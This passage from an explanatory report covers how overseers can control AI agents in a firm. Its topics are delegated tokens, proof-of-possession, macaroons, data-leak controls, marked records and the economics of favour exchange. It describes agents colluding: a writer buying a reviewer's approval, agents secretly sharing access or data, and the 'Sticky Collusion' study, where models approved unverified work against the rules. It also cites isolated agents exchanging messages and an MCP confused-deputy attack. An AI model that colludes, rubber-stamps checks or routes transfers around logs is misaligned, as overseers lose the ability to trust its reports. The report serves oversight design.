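3. It issues a new token that names the writer as the subject and the reviewer as the actor, with its own scope and expiry time.
4. The reviewer uses the new token, and the repository can log both names.

One of the agents could make the request in step 1, but it would then need the other's token. Using the gateway keeps the tokens apart.

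Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the new token names both the writer and the reviewer, from impersonation, in which it names only the writer. Under impersonation, the repository's log looks the same as if the reviewer had used a copy of the writer's key. An exchange that doesn't include the reviewer's token can only produce impersonation, so the overseer should require tokens from both the writer and the reviewer.

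The writer's token can also state who may act for the writer. If the firm doesn't name the reviewer there, the authorization server can refuse the exchange. The server should require programs to identify themselves before an exchange, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens.

If the reviewer delegates to a third agent, the next token can list the whole chain of agents. But under the standard, tools should base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A firm that wants to stop access from reaching the reviewer through an intermediary therefore has to block it at the authorization server, before the token is issued.

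Cancelling the writer's token doesn't automatically cancel a token derived from it. If the reviewer's derived token lasts an hour and the overseer cancels the writer's token after 20 minutes, the reviewer might be able to keep reading for another 40. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this delay. One example token in the standard expires after a minute. With tokens that short, the reviewer would need 60 for an hour's access, and the overseer could end the access within a minute by refusing the next exchange.

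Token exchange is also useful when one tool calls another. MCP forbids servers from forwarding an agent's token to a different service, because that service's log might then show the wrong source and the server's own limits might not apply. The server has to get a separate token for the service. If that token names only the server, the overseer can't tell from the service's log which agent started the request, but a token obtained through exchange can name the agent too. This matters because the permissions in an MCP deployment may span several systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

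### Proving whom an agent works for

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose letting outside services verify that a request comes from an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that the agent has permission for the action. The person would create a digital authorization for a specific agent, and a website or another agent could check that authorization. South and colleagues think this could work much like the way a calendar app gets access to someone's calendar today, though they want more care because agents are more capable and act more independently.

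The proposal suits a service that deals with strangers' agents. Inside the firm, the writer and the reviewer act for the same principal, so knowing the principal doesn't help the overseer tell them apart. Both the authorization and the log therefore have to identify the individual agent.

OAuth doesn't yet provide a consistent way to record which agent is using a permission and who granted it, so companies have to rely on their own conventions (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*). McGuinness proposes a format with separate fields for the registered software, the principal who gave permission and the agent that uses it. This would suit such companies well, but it is an individual's draft, not a standard, and the April version was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

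### Tying a token to one holder

A token from an exchange can still be a bearer credential, so the reviewer could pass it on. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a token that works only with a particular private key. The agent's software creates the private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the software sends a signed proof that contains:

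- the type of request and the web address;
- the time;
- a unique identifier;
- a fingerprint of the token.

With DPoP, the tool refuses a request if the signature or the details don't match, so a copy of the token is useless by itself. If each agent has its own key, the log can link every request to one agent's key. DPoP doesn't change how an overseer withdraws a token or when the token expires.

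DPoP works better against theft than against sharing, because an agent that wants to share access can cooperate with the recipient. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and uses them later on another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls. A tool can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the tool supplies. The firm should also keep the private key in a separate signing service that accepts requests only from the agent's own environment, so that the agent can't give the key away.

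A DPoP proof doesn't cover the contents of a request. In MCP, calls to different tools can go to the same web address, so the proof may not identify the tool. Firms can add the tool's name to the signed details. They also have to add DPoP themselves, since the core MCP rules use bearer tokens.

### Permissions that an agent can narrow but not widen

Token exchange needs an authorization server to issue every new permission. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting any server. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a code that protects the list. The repository computes the first code from a secret key K and the macaroon's identifier, and each new caveat produces a new code from the previous one:

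s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 3 p.m.")

HMAC is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The macaroon contains only the latest authentication code. Suppose the writer has a macaroon with s₁ and wants to let the reviewer read the repository's code until 3 p.m. The writer adds the time limit as the second caveat, calculates s₂ and sends the reviewer the new macaroon. The reviewer can add more caveats, but to remove the time limit it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The repository knows K, so it can recalculate the whole chain and reject any altered list of caveats.

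The writer still has its own macaroon and could share that instead. Macaroons are bearer credentials, as the computing blog Hacking Distributed (2014) explains, so anyone who receives one can use it within its limits.

Macaroons also give the overseer less information than token exchange does. The writer adds a caveat without contacting a server, so there is no record of the transfer at that point. When someone uses the macaroon, the repository can log its identifier and caveats, but the log doesn't show that the reviewer received it unless a caveat names the reviewer.

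The overseer can cancel the original identifier at once, which also cancels every macaroon derived from it, including the writer's. Otherwise, the reviewer's access ends when its time limit runs out. For finer control, a caveat can require fresh confirmation from another service. If the firm runs that service, the firm can withdraw the reviewer's access by refusing to confirm, and the service's log shows who requested confirmation.

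Firms can combine macaroons with OAuth. Madden (2024) describes a design in which OAuth's usual limits serve as caveats, and the authorization server reports the earlier of the original and added expiry times. But he lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

### The confused deputy

An agent may use a tool for another agent without realising it. In a confused deputy problem, someone who lacks permission to do something gets a permitted program to do it for them. For example, a reviewing agent might ask a writing agent to attach everything that supports a figure, and the writing agent might include code that the reviewing agent isn't allowed to see.

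The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance describes an attack on an MCP server that connects many programs to an outside service under a single identity. A user approves the first program, and the outside service stores the approval. An attacker then registers a second program and gets the user to open a link. The outside service skips its approval page because the request carries the same identity as before, and the attacker gains the user's access. To prevent this, the MCP server must get the user's separate approval for each program before it contacts the outside service.

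The repository can log the same authorised read whether the writer was tricked into using its access for another agent (a confused deputy) or did so knowingly in exchange for something. The overseer therefore shouldn't treat the log as proof of collusion. Penalising a writer that was unaware of the problem won't prevent the next mistake.

The firm can reduce the risk by having the writer use a delegated token that names the reviewer whenever it handles one of the reviewer's requests. The repository can then refuse files that the reviewer isn't allowed to read. This works only if the writer can identify who sent each request, so the messaging system should label each message with its true sender. Delegated tokens don't stop a writer that deliberately uses its own token.

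### One hour in the repository

Suppose the writer agrees to let the reviewer read the repository from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. The writer reads 25 files in that hour for its own work, and the reviewer wants to read another 40.

| | Copied key | Exchanged token | Request carried out by the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository's log | 65 reads by the writer | 25 reads by the writer, 40 by the reviewer acting for the writer | 65 reads by the writer |
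| What the reviewer can do | Anything the writer can | Read files | Read the copies it receives |
| Access at 3:01 p.m. | Continues until someone cancels the key | None | Continues as long as the writer agrees to help |
| How the overseer can stop it early | Cancel the key, which also stops the writer | Cancel the token, though it may work until 3 p.m. | Block the writer's access or its messages to the reviewer |

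With a copied key, the one-hour limit is only a promise between the two agents. The log might show requests from an unfamiliar machine, but it may not if the agents share a machine. When the writer carries out the request itself, the reads come from its usual machine, so the overseer has to look for the transfer in messages or shared folders.

None of the three methods lets the firm take back what the reviewer has read. The code may also contain other credentials. GitGuardian estimates that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to have credentials in their code. An hour of reading could give the reviewer keys that work for months, so the firm should scan the repository and replace any keys it finds before allowing the exchange.

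The overseer can meter each agent's use only with the exchanged token, whose record shows who received access, from whom, for how long and for how many reads. The other two methods give an accurate total of 65 reads but don't show how many each agent made.

The overseer can't tell from the record of an exchange whether the access was a payment, but can use the record to choose which approvals to check. If a person rechecks half of the reports that the reviewer approves after receiving access from the writer, and always recognises a bought approval, the chance of detection is 50%, well above the 30% at which this deal fails. A writer that wanted to pay the reviewer would then have a reason to carry out the requests itself instead of granting access, so the firm also needs to watch for reads that don't fit the writer's own tasks.

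## Controlling what data agents can pass on

When a reviewing agent's access to a repository ends, it still has everything it copied. Agents can also keep copies of clients' tables, research notes, working prompts and the conclusions they draw from them. They can use any of this material to pay other agents, and because they keep their own copies, they can pay several agents with the same file.

The writer can trade that file to each agent only once, because a second copy is worth nothing to an agent that has the first. To get an approval every week, it would need something new to trade every week. A source that changes daily, such as a client's sales feed, is therefore more useful for side payments than an archive.

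The value of data also depends on who else has it. If all six agents can read a list of reliable suppliers, none of them will do a favour to get it. Sharing data can also leave the giver worse off. Suppose the writer has a prompt that earns it better ratings than the programmer. If losing this lead costs the writer $3 and the prompt is worth $6 to the programmer, k is only 2.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) compares a seller of information to a monopolist who has a reason to cut the price after the first sales. If buyers expect the price to fall, they offer less from the start.

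### Arrow's information paradox

Buyers can't judge information without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Economists trace this paradox to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

Suppose the writer offers the reviewer a set of notes for another task, and good notes would be worth $6 to the reviewer. If the writer sends them first, the reviewer can keep them and still refuse to approve the report. If the reviewer approves first, the writer can send worthless notes. A reviewer that thinks this is 50% likely values the offer at $3, which is less than the $5 it wants for an approval. As with model calls of uncertain quality, these risks matter less if the two agents deal with each other often.

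### A market in which buyers forget

AI agents might avoid the paradox because software can forget, as Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, proposed. They built a simulated market called the Information Bazaar, where agents traded passages from 725 research papers on language models. A purchase had five steps:

1. A buyer agent posted a question and a maximum budget on a bulletin board.
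2. Vendor agents searched their documents and replied with offers. Each offer contained the text itself and a fixed price.
3. Software narrowed the offers to three. The buyer's language model read them and decided which to buy.
4. The buyer's memory lost every passage it had rejected. It kept the passages it had paid for and could use them to ask follow-up questions.
5. The buyer answered its principal's question using only what it had bought.

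Rahaman and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as buyers. One of the offers was a "gold passage" that answered the question. When the buyers could read the passages instead of only the titles, GPT-4 bought only the gold passage 17% more often, Llama 2 18% more often and GPT-3.5 5% more often.

The buyers were less reliable about price. In one test, they saw two rewordings of the same passage, so buying both wasted money. GPT-3.5 avoided buying both only when it first simulated a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. In another test, the price of the gold passage ranged from $0 to $80 while two alternatives stayed at $10. Both GPT models switched to the alternatives as the price rose, but Llama 2 tended to avoid the cheapest offers, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

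The team then ran the whole market with Llama 2 and budgets of $10 to $200. Larger budgets produced better answers, but the improvement stopped at about $50 for buyers that couldn't read before they bought. For the same spending, buyers that could read first gave better answers. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 judgements, it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

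Current models are far more capable, so these error rates are now mainly of historical interest. With better models, the design still depends on the market controlling the buyers' memories so that no buyer can secretly keep a passage it has rejected. A writer and a reviewer that make a private deal have no market operator to do this.

### Making agents forget

Later researchers looked for ways to make the promise to forget believable. Schlegel and Sun point out that a program could keep a hidden copy unless some technology prevents it. They suggest a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. They use game theory to show how trade in information becomes possible when a buyer can commit to forgetting what it doesn't buy. They also note that researchers have demonstrated attacks on TEEs.

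*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who wants to sell an idea. The inventor's agent and the investor's agent negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). If they fail to agree, the program deletes what they said. In the model, this makes disclosure safe for the inventor, and the result still holds when the agents make errors at a moderate rate.

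In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether real models would behave this way. They had ten models play the seller's agent for ten inventions, in 2,000 runs. They varied what the agent learned about its environment, and another model scored how much of the invention the agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Evidence about the environment | Average disclosure |
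|---|---|
| No TEE | 0.30 |
| A statement that the agent is in a TEE | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a check that passes | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and a check that fails | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed, but the effect of a passed check varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, whereas GPT-4o revealed much less than with the statement alone. None of the runs took place in a real TEE, and disclosure only indirectly measures how safe a model considers its environment.

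The second row of the table matters most to an overseer because one unsupported sentence raised disclosure by almost half. A firm therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's caution to protect a client's data. TEEs can also work against the overseer. In Bottazzi and Park's arrangement, the principals receive the final agreement but no transcript, and they receive nothing if the talks fail. A firm that lets its agents negotiate this way loses the record it would need to find a side payment.

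Reading the information first doesn't fully solve the buyer's problem either. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of evidence raises this estimate to 40%, but a second piece would bring it back down to 20%. If the seller's pay depends on how useful the evidence looks to the buyer, the seller earns more by showing only the first piece.

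Their remedy lets the buyer's agent buy more information about an offer before deciding, and use everything it has bought in the final decision. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what is on offer would prefer this to any other method in the class they study. In the six-agent firm, the reviewer could inspect the writer's notes and still overvalue them, because it doesn't know that half the figures are out of date.

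### Disclosure as part of a bargain

An agent can also improve its terms of trade by revealing things about itself. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Priced Micro-Markets*, model an agent that chooses a level of disclosure, s, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Disclosure attracts customers because they can check what the agent can do. It also has a privacy cost, which climbs steeply when the agent reveals such things as customer lists. With sample numbers in their formulas, the agent's net gain in dollars is:

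9s/(1 + s) − 4s²

The best level is s = 0.5, where the agent gains $3 of business at a privacy cost of $1. Revealing everything would bring in $4.50 at a cost of $4.

In this model, disclosure changes the price of a service but isn't itself the payment, although an agent could offer it in return for a discount. The proposal is theoretical and inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to the text, agents with verifiable information should get higher prices, but under one theorem, more disclosure lowers prices.

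The formula can still show what happens when an agent reveals someone else's secrets. Suppose the firm bears the whole privacy cost but its agent counts only a quarter of it. The agent then maximises 9s/(1 + s) − s², which it does by revealing everything. The net gain, counting the full cost, falls from $2 to 50 cents.

### How websites charge agents for content

Websites can avoid part of Arrow's paradox by charging before they show anything. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, so it can collect payment for them. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes the company's first attempt, which let site owners charge for each fetch by an AI crawler, a program that gathers web pages for AI companies.

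The successor, the Monetization Gateway, will let site owners charge any caller for web pages, datasets, APIs or MCP tools, according to Lohe, Ridgely and Papper in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*. The gateway passes a request to the site only after the caller has paid in stablecoins over x402. Owners write the rules, which might charge 1 cent for every request to a premium section, up to $2 for generating an image, or nothing to callers who already have an account.

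On 30 September 2026, the gateway was in closed beta for eligible buyers and sellers in the US, with wide availability planned by early 2027 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*). Cloudflare names its own AI Gateway, Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits among the first users. Amazon Web Services took a similar step in June by letting publishers charge agents for each request in USDC, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant.

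The buyer still pays without seeing the content, but at a cent per request a bad purchase costs very little. Lohe and colleagues describe no way for the seller to control copies after the gateway delivers them. If the firm's purchaser buys a dataset for 40 cents, the seller receives 40 cents whether one agent uses it or all six do. The purchaser could also give a copy to another company's agent, and the seller's records would still show one sale.

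### Why bytes are a poor measure of value

Some sellers will charge by the size of the data. Lohe and colleagues give the example of an upload service that costs 0.1 cents plus 1 cent per megabyte. An overseer could likewise count the bytes each agent sends, which is easy to automate, but the count is a poor measure of the data's value.

Suppose one of the firm's clients is a retail chain whose data is a 40 MB table with 200,000 rows on sales, stock orders and leases. The data analyst studies the table and concludes, "The northern stores will close in March." That sentence is 40 bytes long, a millionth of the size of the table. At the upload price above, sending the table would cost about 40 cents and sending the sentence would cost a tenth of a cent.

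Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh value information by the decision it improves. They compare the result of the best decision with the information to the result of the decision the buyer would otherwise have made, and subtract the price. Take a wholesaler's agent that has to decide whether to order stock for the northern stores. It earns $100 if they stay open and loses $300 if they close, and it puts the chance of closure at 20%. Without more information, ordering is worth:

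0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300 = $20

So the wholesaler's agent plans to place the order. If the analyst says the stores will close, the agent cancels and avoids losing $300. If the analyst says they will stay open, the agent orders as planned and gains nothing. Two messages of about the same length are therefore worth $300 and $0. Before the agent knows which it will receive, a reliable answer is worth 0.2 × $300, or $60.

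For this decision, the whole table is worth at most the same $60, minus the cost of analysing it, and it is worth nothing if the agent has to decide before it can finish the analysis. The table could be worth more for other purposes. For example, a competitor might want the sales of every store. The overseer therefore has to consider what a recipient could do with the data, which no counter can measure.

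### Deciding which data to protect

The overseer can start by sorting the firm's datasets by how much harm a leak would do and how useful the data would be to agents that don't have it. Harmless but useful data should be open to all six agents, because they can't pay each other with data that everyone can already read. Putting an internal price on the data would make it useful as payment. If agents had to pay $6 from their budgets for a dataset, a free copy from another agent would save the recipient $6, enough to buy an approval.

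Agents should have access to client data only for tasks that need it. A conclusion drawn from the data should keep the classification of its source until a person lowers it. Otherwise, a sentence about the northern stores would count as an ordinary message even though the table it came from is confidential.

Classifying data identifies what to protect but doesn't stop an agent from passing it on. Classification can also miss facts that are revealed only when data is combined. For example, a list of leases and a delivery schedule might each seem harmless but together reveal which stores are about to close.

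### Limiting and logging what agents read

An agent can't pass on data it never received, so the most dependable control is to limit what the source gives it. If the writer's report needs monthly sales for 12 regions over two years, the database can return those 288 totals instead of 200,000 rows. This protects the individual records, but the totals may still reveal the decline of the northern stores. The limit also slows honest work when the writer has a question nobody planned for.

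For the data that agents do read, the database should log the agent, the task, the table, the columns and the number of rows. As with API calls, the system that assigns the work should issue the task labels. The overseer can then find two kinds of unusual reading:

- an agent that reads one client's data while its only task is for another client;
- an agent that reads a whole table for a task that normally needs a tenth of it.

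The log doesn't show when an agent reuses data that it first read for a good reason. If the analyst reads the client's table on Monday for its own report and tells the wholesaler's agent about the stores on Friday, every entry in the log is correct and none looks suspicious.

The firm can also help prevent this by starting each task with an empty memory and deleting the agent's working files at the end, much as the Information Bazaar removed passages that buyers rejected. The analyst would then no longer have the conclusion on Friday. But it could still pass it on during Monday's task, and deleting its files doesn't remove copies that other agents already hold. The agents also lose useful experience, so the firm might let them keep notes that a person has approved.

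### Limiting what leaves

The overseer can also restrict outgoing messages and files by recipient, size and content. A list of permitted recipients would stop the analyst from messaging the wholesaler's agent directly, but it wouldn't help with the writer and the reviewer, who have to communicate. A limit of 1 MB a day would make the 40 MB table take 40 days to send, but it wouldn't delay the sentence about the stores.

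A separate model could read outgoing messages, compare them with the client's confidential data, and hold any that seem to reveal it. It would probably recognise a plain statement that the stores will close, but it might miss a vague one, such as advice to "wait until spring". It would also sometimes hold messages that reveal nothing confidential. If the agents send 2,000 messages a day and the model wrongly holds 1% of them, a person has to release 20 each day.

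If agents need to exchange only a few kinds of information, the firm can replace free text with a form. For example, a reviewer could report errors on a form with fields for the page, the type of error and its severity. This leaves no room for a table and little for an unrelated conclusion, but it also prevents the reviewer from explaining an unusual problem.

### Marking records

Marks can help the overseer recognise a copy after an agent passes it on. The firm adds a few invented rows to the client's table, such as stores that don't exist, and uses different rows in each agent's copy. If one of these rows turns up in the reviewer's folder or in another company's data, the overseer knows whose copy it came from.

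The chance of success depends on how much of the table the recipient gets. If a copy contains m marked rows and the recipient receives a random fraction f of the table, the chance that it receives at least one of them is about:

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If 20 rows of the table are marked, a recipient that gets a tenth of the table has an 88% chance of receiving at least one marked row. The chance falls to 18% for a recipient that gets a hundredth of the table, and a recipient that gets only the one-line conclusion receives no marked rows.

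The overseer also has to find the copy. Software can search the firm's shared folders and messages for the marked rows, but the firm usually can't search another company's systems. Finding a marked row shows that data moved, but not why. Invented stores can also distort honest analysis, so the firm has to keep a private list of them and exclude them from its totals.

### Access is easier to meter than onward transfer

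Every authorised read of the client's table goes through the database, so one log can count them all. Once an agent has read the data, it can reword them and pass them on in a message, a shared file or a report. To track this, the overseer would have to watch every channel and understand everything in it. Barriers between agents can also fail on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

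An overseer with limited time should therefore first limit what each agent can read, and assume that an agent could pass on anything it has read. If only the analyst and the writer can read the client's table, an investigation into a leak starts with two agents instead of six. The log can show when each of them read the table and for which task, but not which of them told the wholesaler's agent about the stores.

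## Recognising exchanges of favours

Agents can exchange favours instead of money, credit, access or data. A favour is work, help or an approval that one agent gives another because it expects something in return later, with no record of who owes what. For example, a writing agent might tidy up a reviewing agent's notes on Monday, and on Thursday the reviewer might approve the writer's report without checking it. A promise of access to future tasks can work the same way.

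People often trade favours when they can't pay each other. Argyres and Zanarone (2026), in *Management Rotation as a Mechanism to Support Favor Exchanges in Organizations*, point out that large firms often stop their divisions from paying each other for unplanned help, because the payments would distort their accounts. Managers instead lend each other engineers or equipment and expect the same in return. These exchanges usually help the firm, but an agent and its checker who trade favours in the same way harm the firm.

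### When favours last

Suppose two agents work together over repeated rounds. In each round, each agent has a probability p of needing the other's help. The agent that receives help gains b, and the agent that gives it loses c. An agent that refuses to help never gets help from this partner again. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the current one. This weight depends partly on how likely the two are to meet again.

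A future round of cooperation is worth p(b − c) to each agent on average. The next round has a weight of δ, the one after that δ², and so on, and these weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). An agent therefore helps only if:

c ≤ δp(b − c)/(1 − δ)

*Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) values a lasting favour relationship in essentially this way. If b is $10, c is $4 and p is 0.2, a future round is worth $1.20, and δ must be at least 0.77 for the exchange to work. At δ = 0.9, the relationship is worth $10.80, so an agent will spend $4 to keep it. At δ = 0.5, it is worth only $1.20, so the exchange fails.

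An overseer can lower δ by pairing the agents with new partners. Suppose each agent gives the next round a weight of 0.95 as long as the pair stays together, and the overseer splits the pair after each round with probability s. Then δ is 0.95(1 − s), and the exchange fails once s exceeds 19%. This assumes that the two agents don't work together again.

Penalties also make these exchanges harder to sustain. If each side pays an average of $1 in penalties per favour, δ must be at least 0.86 for the exchange to last. At an average of $3 each, the penalties equal the $6 that a favour gains the pair, so the exchange fails however much the agents care about the future.

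Swapping roles can have the opposite effect to swapping partners. Argyres and Zanarone model two divisions, one of which needs help more often than the other. Suppose the reviewer gives help in 25% of rounds but needs it in only 15%, with the same costs and benefits as before. The relationship is then worth 50 cents a round to the reviewer, which keeps helping only if δ is at least 0.89. If the two agents swap jobs at random, each can expect $1.20 a round, and a δ of 0.77 is enough. Tirole's remedy works only if the reviewer gets a different partner. An overseer who instead has the writer and the reviewer take turns checking each other may strengthen their exchange.

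Other agents can also keep an exchange going. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies communities in which any two people meet too rarely to sustain favours by themselves. A person who refuses a favour may lose several relationships at once, and in the stable patterns any two people who exchange favours have a friend in common. At δ = 0.5, a $4 favour isn't worth doing to keep one relationship worth $1.20, but it is worth doing to keep four of them. The six agents have enough partners for this, but they would have to tell each other about refusals, and the overseer may be able to read those messages.

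The value of a favour also depends on how easily an agent can get the same help elsewhere. *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2023) shows that when favours can replace one another, each additional relationship is worth less than the last. The firm could lower the value of favours by offering a shared helper agent, which, unlike rotation, makes honest work easier. If the helper does the same job for $6, a favour is worth $6 instead of $10, and trading favours requires a δ of at least 0.91.

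### How agents could keep score without a ledger

The condition above assumes that each agent can tell when the other refuses to help, but often it can't. If the programmer says it has no time to look at the analyst's code, it may be busy or it may be avoiding the work. *Trading favors* (Hopenhayn and Hauser, 2004) credits the economist Markus Möbius with a model of this problem, published in 2001. In his model, two players get random chances to give each other something that the receiver values more than the giver does, and only the player who gets a chance knows about it.

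One solution is to keep count with imaginary chips. Both players start with the same number. A player gives up a chip for each favour it receives, gains one for each favour it does, and can't ask for help when it has none left. If the writer and the reviewer each start with three chips, neither can ever be more than three favours ahead. Neither has to know why the other didn't help, because an agent that keeps refusing soon runs out of chips.

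*Trading Favors* (Hauser and Hopenhayn, 2008) finds that players can do considerably better with more flexible rules. In the best arrangements it finds, a player that is already owed a lot gets less credit for another favour. The player in the weaker position also becomes better off during periods without favours, which the paper calls forgiveness. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) similarly finds that players gain if the favour one owes the other can shrink over time.

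An overseer shouldn't expect the favours between two agents to balance. An agent that reviews another's work might do two small favours and receive one large one, or forgive a debt after a month with little activity. The return may also be of a different kind, so an overseer who counts only approvals would see what the reviewer gives but not what it receives.

### Agents that waive a rule for each other

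*Sticky Collusion* provides the most detailed evidence on how such arrangements persist between current models, based on 1,325 runs with three models. Two agents each checked a small program for bugs. They then had two rounds of messages, each of up to 200 characters, to convince each other that they had done the work correctly. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fitted in the messages, so an agent that followed the rules always had to reject its partner's work.

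An agent earned 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work was right, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on the agent's work was right. Most of the work was correct, so the rewards favoured acceptance. When both agents had accepted in two episodes, the experiment saved their history, then resumed it several times with one thing changed. Each model had 15 such histories. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes that followed.

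| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance without the log cost 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
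| Rewards stopped and a fresh agent replaced one of the two | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this game, an agent earned 10 points for itself by accepting correct work, so it had a reason to accept even if its partner never did anything in return. Doing a favour means giving something up, so the agents' approval of each other's work was not necessarily an exchange of favours, even though both benefited.

The last row of the table provides a better test. After the swap, the fresh agent rejected its partner's work every time. An agent that was trading favours would have stopped helping, but the agents that kept their memory went on accepting the newcomer's unverified work in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of their verdicts. When GPT-6-Luna's agents were told that they had a new partner, the rate stayed at 73%, and they never mentioned the change in the 146 reasons they gave for their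 verdicts.

Two of the models showed a hint of reciprocity. GPT-6-Luna's and Gemini's agents became stricter with a new partner that rejected their work, after accepting 88% and 100% of verdicts with their old partners. They may have been responding to the refusals, or the new partner's messages may have reminded them of the rule.

Colluding agents also showed little reciprocity in the warning and audit tests described earlier. When they turned down work that might be wrong, their partner had just reminded them that it had accepted their last piece of work and asked them to do the same. When they told the auditor the truth about the missing log, they knew their partner would lose 10 points.

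*Sticky Collusion* therefore treats the behaviour as a convention, in which the agents had learned that a summary was good enough evidence and kept acting on this after the reason for it had gone. This explanation fits the results better than trade does. However, only GPT-6-Luna took the two direct tests, with ten histories, and none of its pairs had ever made an explicit agreement, whereas four of DeepSeek's 15 pairs and five of Gemini's had. The study also used a rule that was impossible to follow, so it shows little about agents that could do a proper check and choose not to.

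A convention needs a different remedy from a bargain. With the character limit removed and errors planted in one agent's work, the formerly colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases. So an overseer who finds a reviewer approving reports without the required evidence should first check whether the reviewer can get that evidence. If the rules require it to read sources it has no permission to open, granting that permission may solve the problem.

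### Barter, IOUs and money

Favours are easiest to trade between two agents that regularly need each other. In a larger group, an agent might have to do a favour for one agent and get one back from another. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas tested whether agents built on language models could manage this kind of trade. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. The agents took one action each per round and succeeded if they ended up with the good they wanted.

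Rohit and Imas tried four arrangements:

- **Barter.** The agents negotiated swaps in pairs. This worked for very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded.
- **Central planning.** A planner coordinated the trades, which improved the results only slightly.
- **IOUs.** The agents could promise each other something later. A few more trades took place, but the improvement didn't carry over to larger groups.
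- **Money.** The agents made bids and offers on an exchange, and all of them got what they wanted.

The number of possible pairs in barter grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 28 for 8 agents to 66 for 12, whereas the work with the exchange grows only linearly. In a run with 8 agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

An IOU becomes money when a third agent accepts it as payment. The writer could then repay the reviewer with a favour that the programmer owes the writer. The agents never started using IOUs this way, although the models recognised in conversation that it would be sensible. This suggests that favours between agents will mostly stay within pairs unless somebody builds a system for passing them on.

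The experiment was small and reported in a blog post, and newer models may do better. It also doesn't isolate the effect of money, because the agents received a working exchange at the same time, whose prices stayed fixed in the 8-agent run. Each agent wanted only one thing, so the experiment didn't test the repeated dealings that make favours possible. The writer and the reviewer work together every week, so they don't need an exchange.

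### Turning favours into entries

An overseer could make help easier to count by requiring agents to pay for it openly. EpochX, a marketplace that Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpochX*, describe, lets people and AI agents pay each other for tasks in credits. A transaction works as follows:

1. The requester posts a task with a bounty, and the platform locks that number of credits.
2. A person or agent claims the task. It can split the task into subtasks and offer bounties for them, as long as these add up to no more than the original bounty.
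3. The platform records the progress of the task, the tools that the agents use and the intermediate results.
4. The requester reviews the work. The platform pays the bounty if the requester accepts it and pays nothing otherwise.

If another agent later reuses a method that came out of the task, its creator earns more credits.

In one case, an agent made two promotional videos for a bounty of 50 credits. In another, the requester rejected the first draft of an academic paper for thin research and weak charts, then accepted a revision of about 12,000 words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence consists of cases like these, and they haven't yet tested the marketplace at scale.

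If the six agents used such a system, the reviewer would have to post a task to get help with its notes. The overseer could then see who helped whom, with what and for how many credits.

The system doesn't record help that nobody posts as a task. It also relies on the requester to judge the work, and judging it leniently can itself be a favour. The writer could use the marketplace to pay for an approval. It might offer the reviewer 50 credits for a summary that usually costs 10 and accept whatever the reviewer delivers, so that the extra 40 credits look like ordinary pay. The overseer would have to compare bounties for similar tasks to notice this.

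Credits can also make side payments easier. If the reviewer doesn't need the writer's help, a favour from the writer is worth nothing to it, but the reviewer could spend 40 credits on help from any other agent. Wang and colleagues plan to explore linking credits to stablecoins, which would make the credits even more useful. A firm that wants the record without creating a new currency could have agents register their requests for help without attaching a price.

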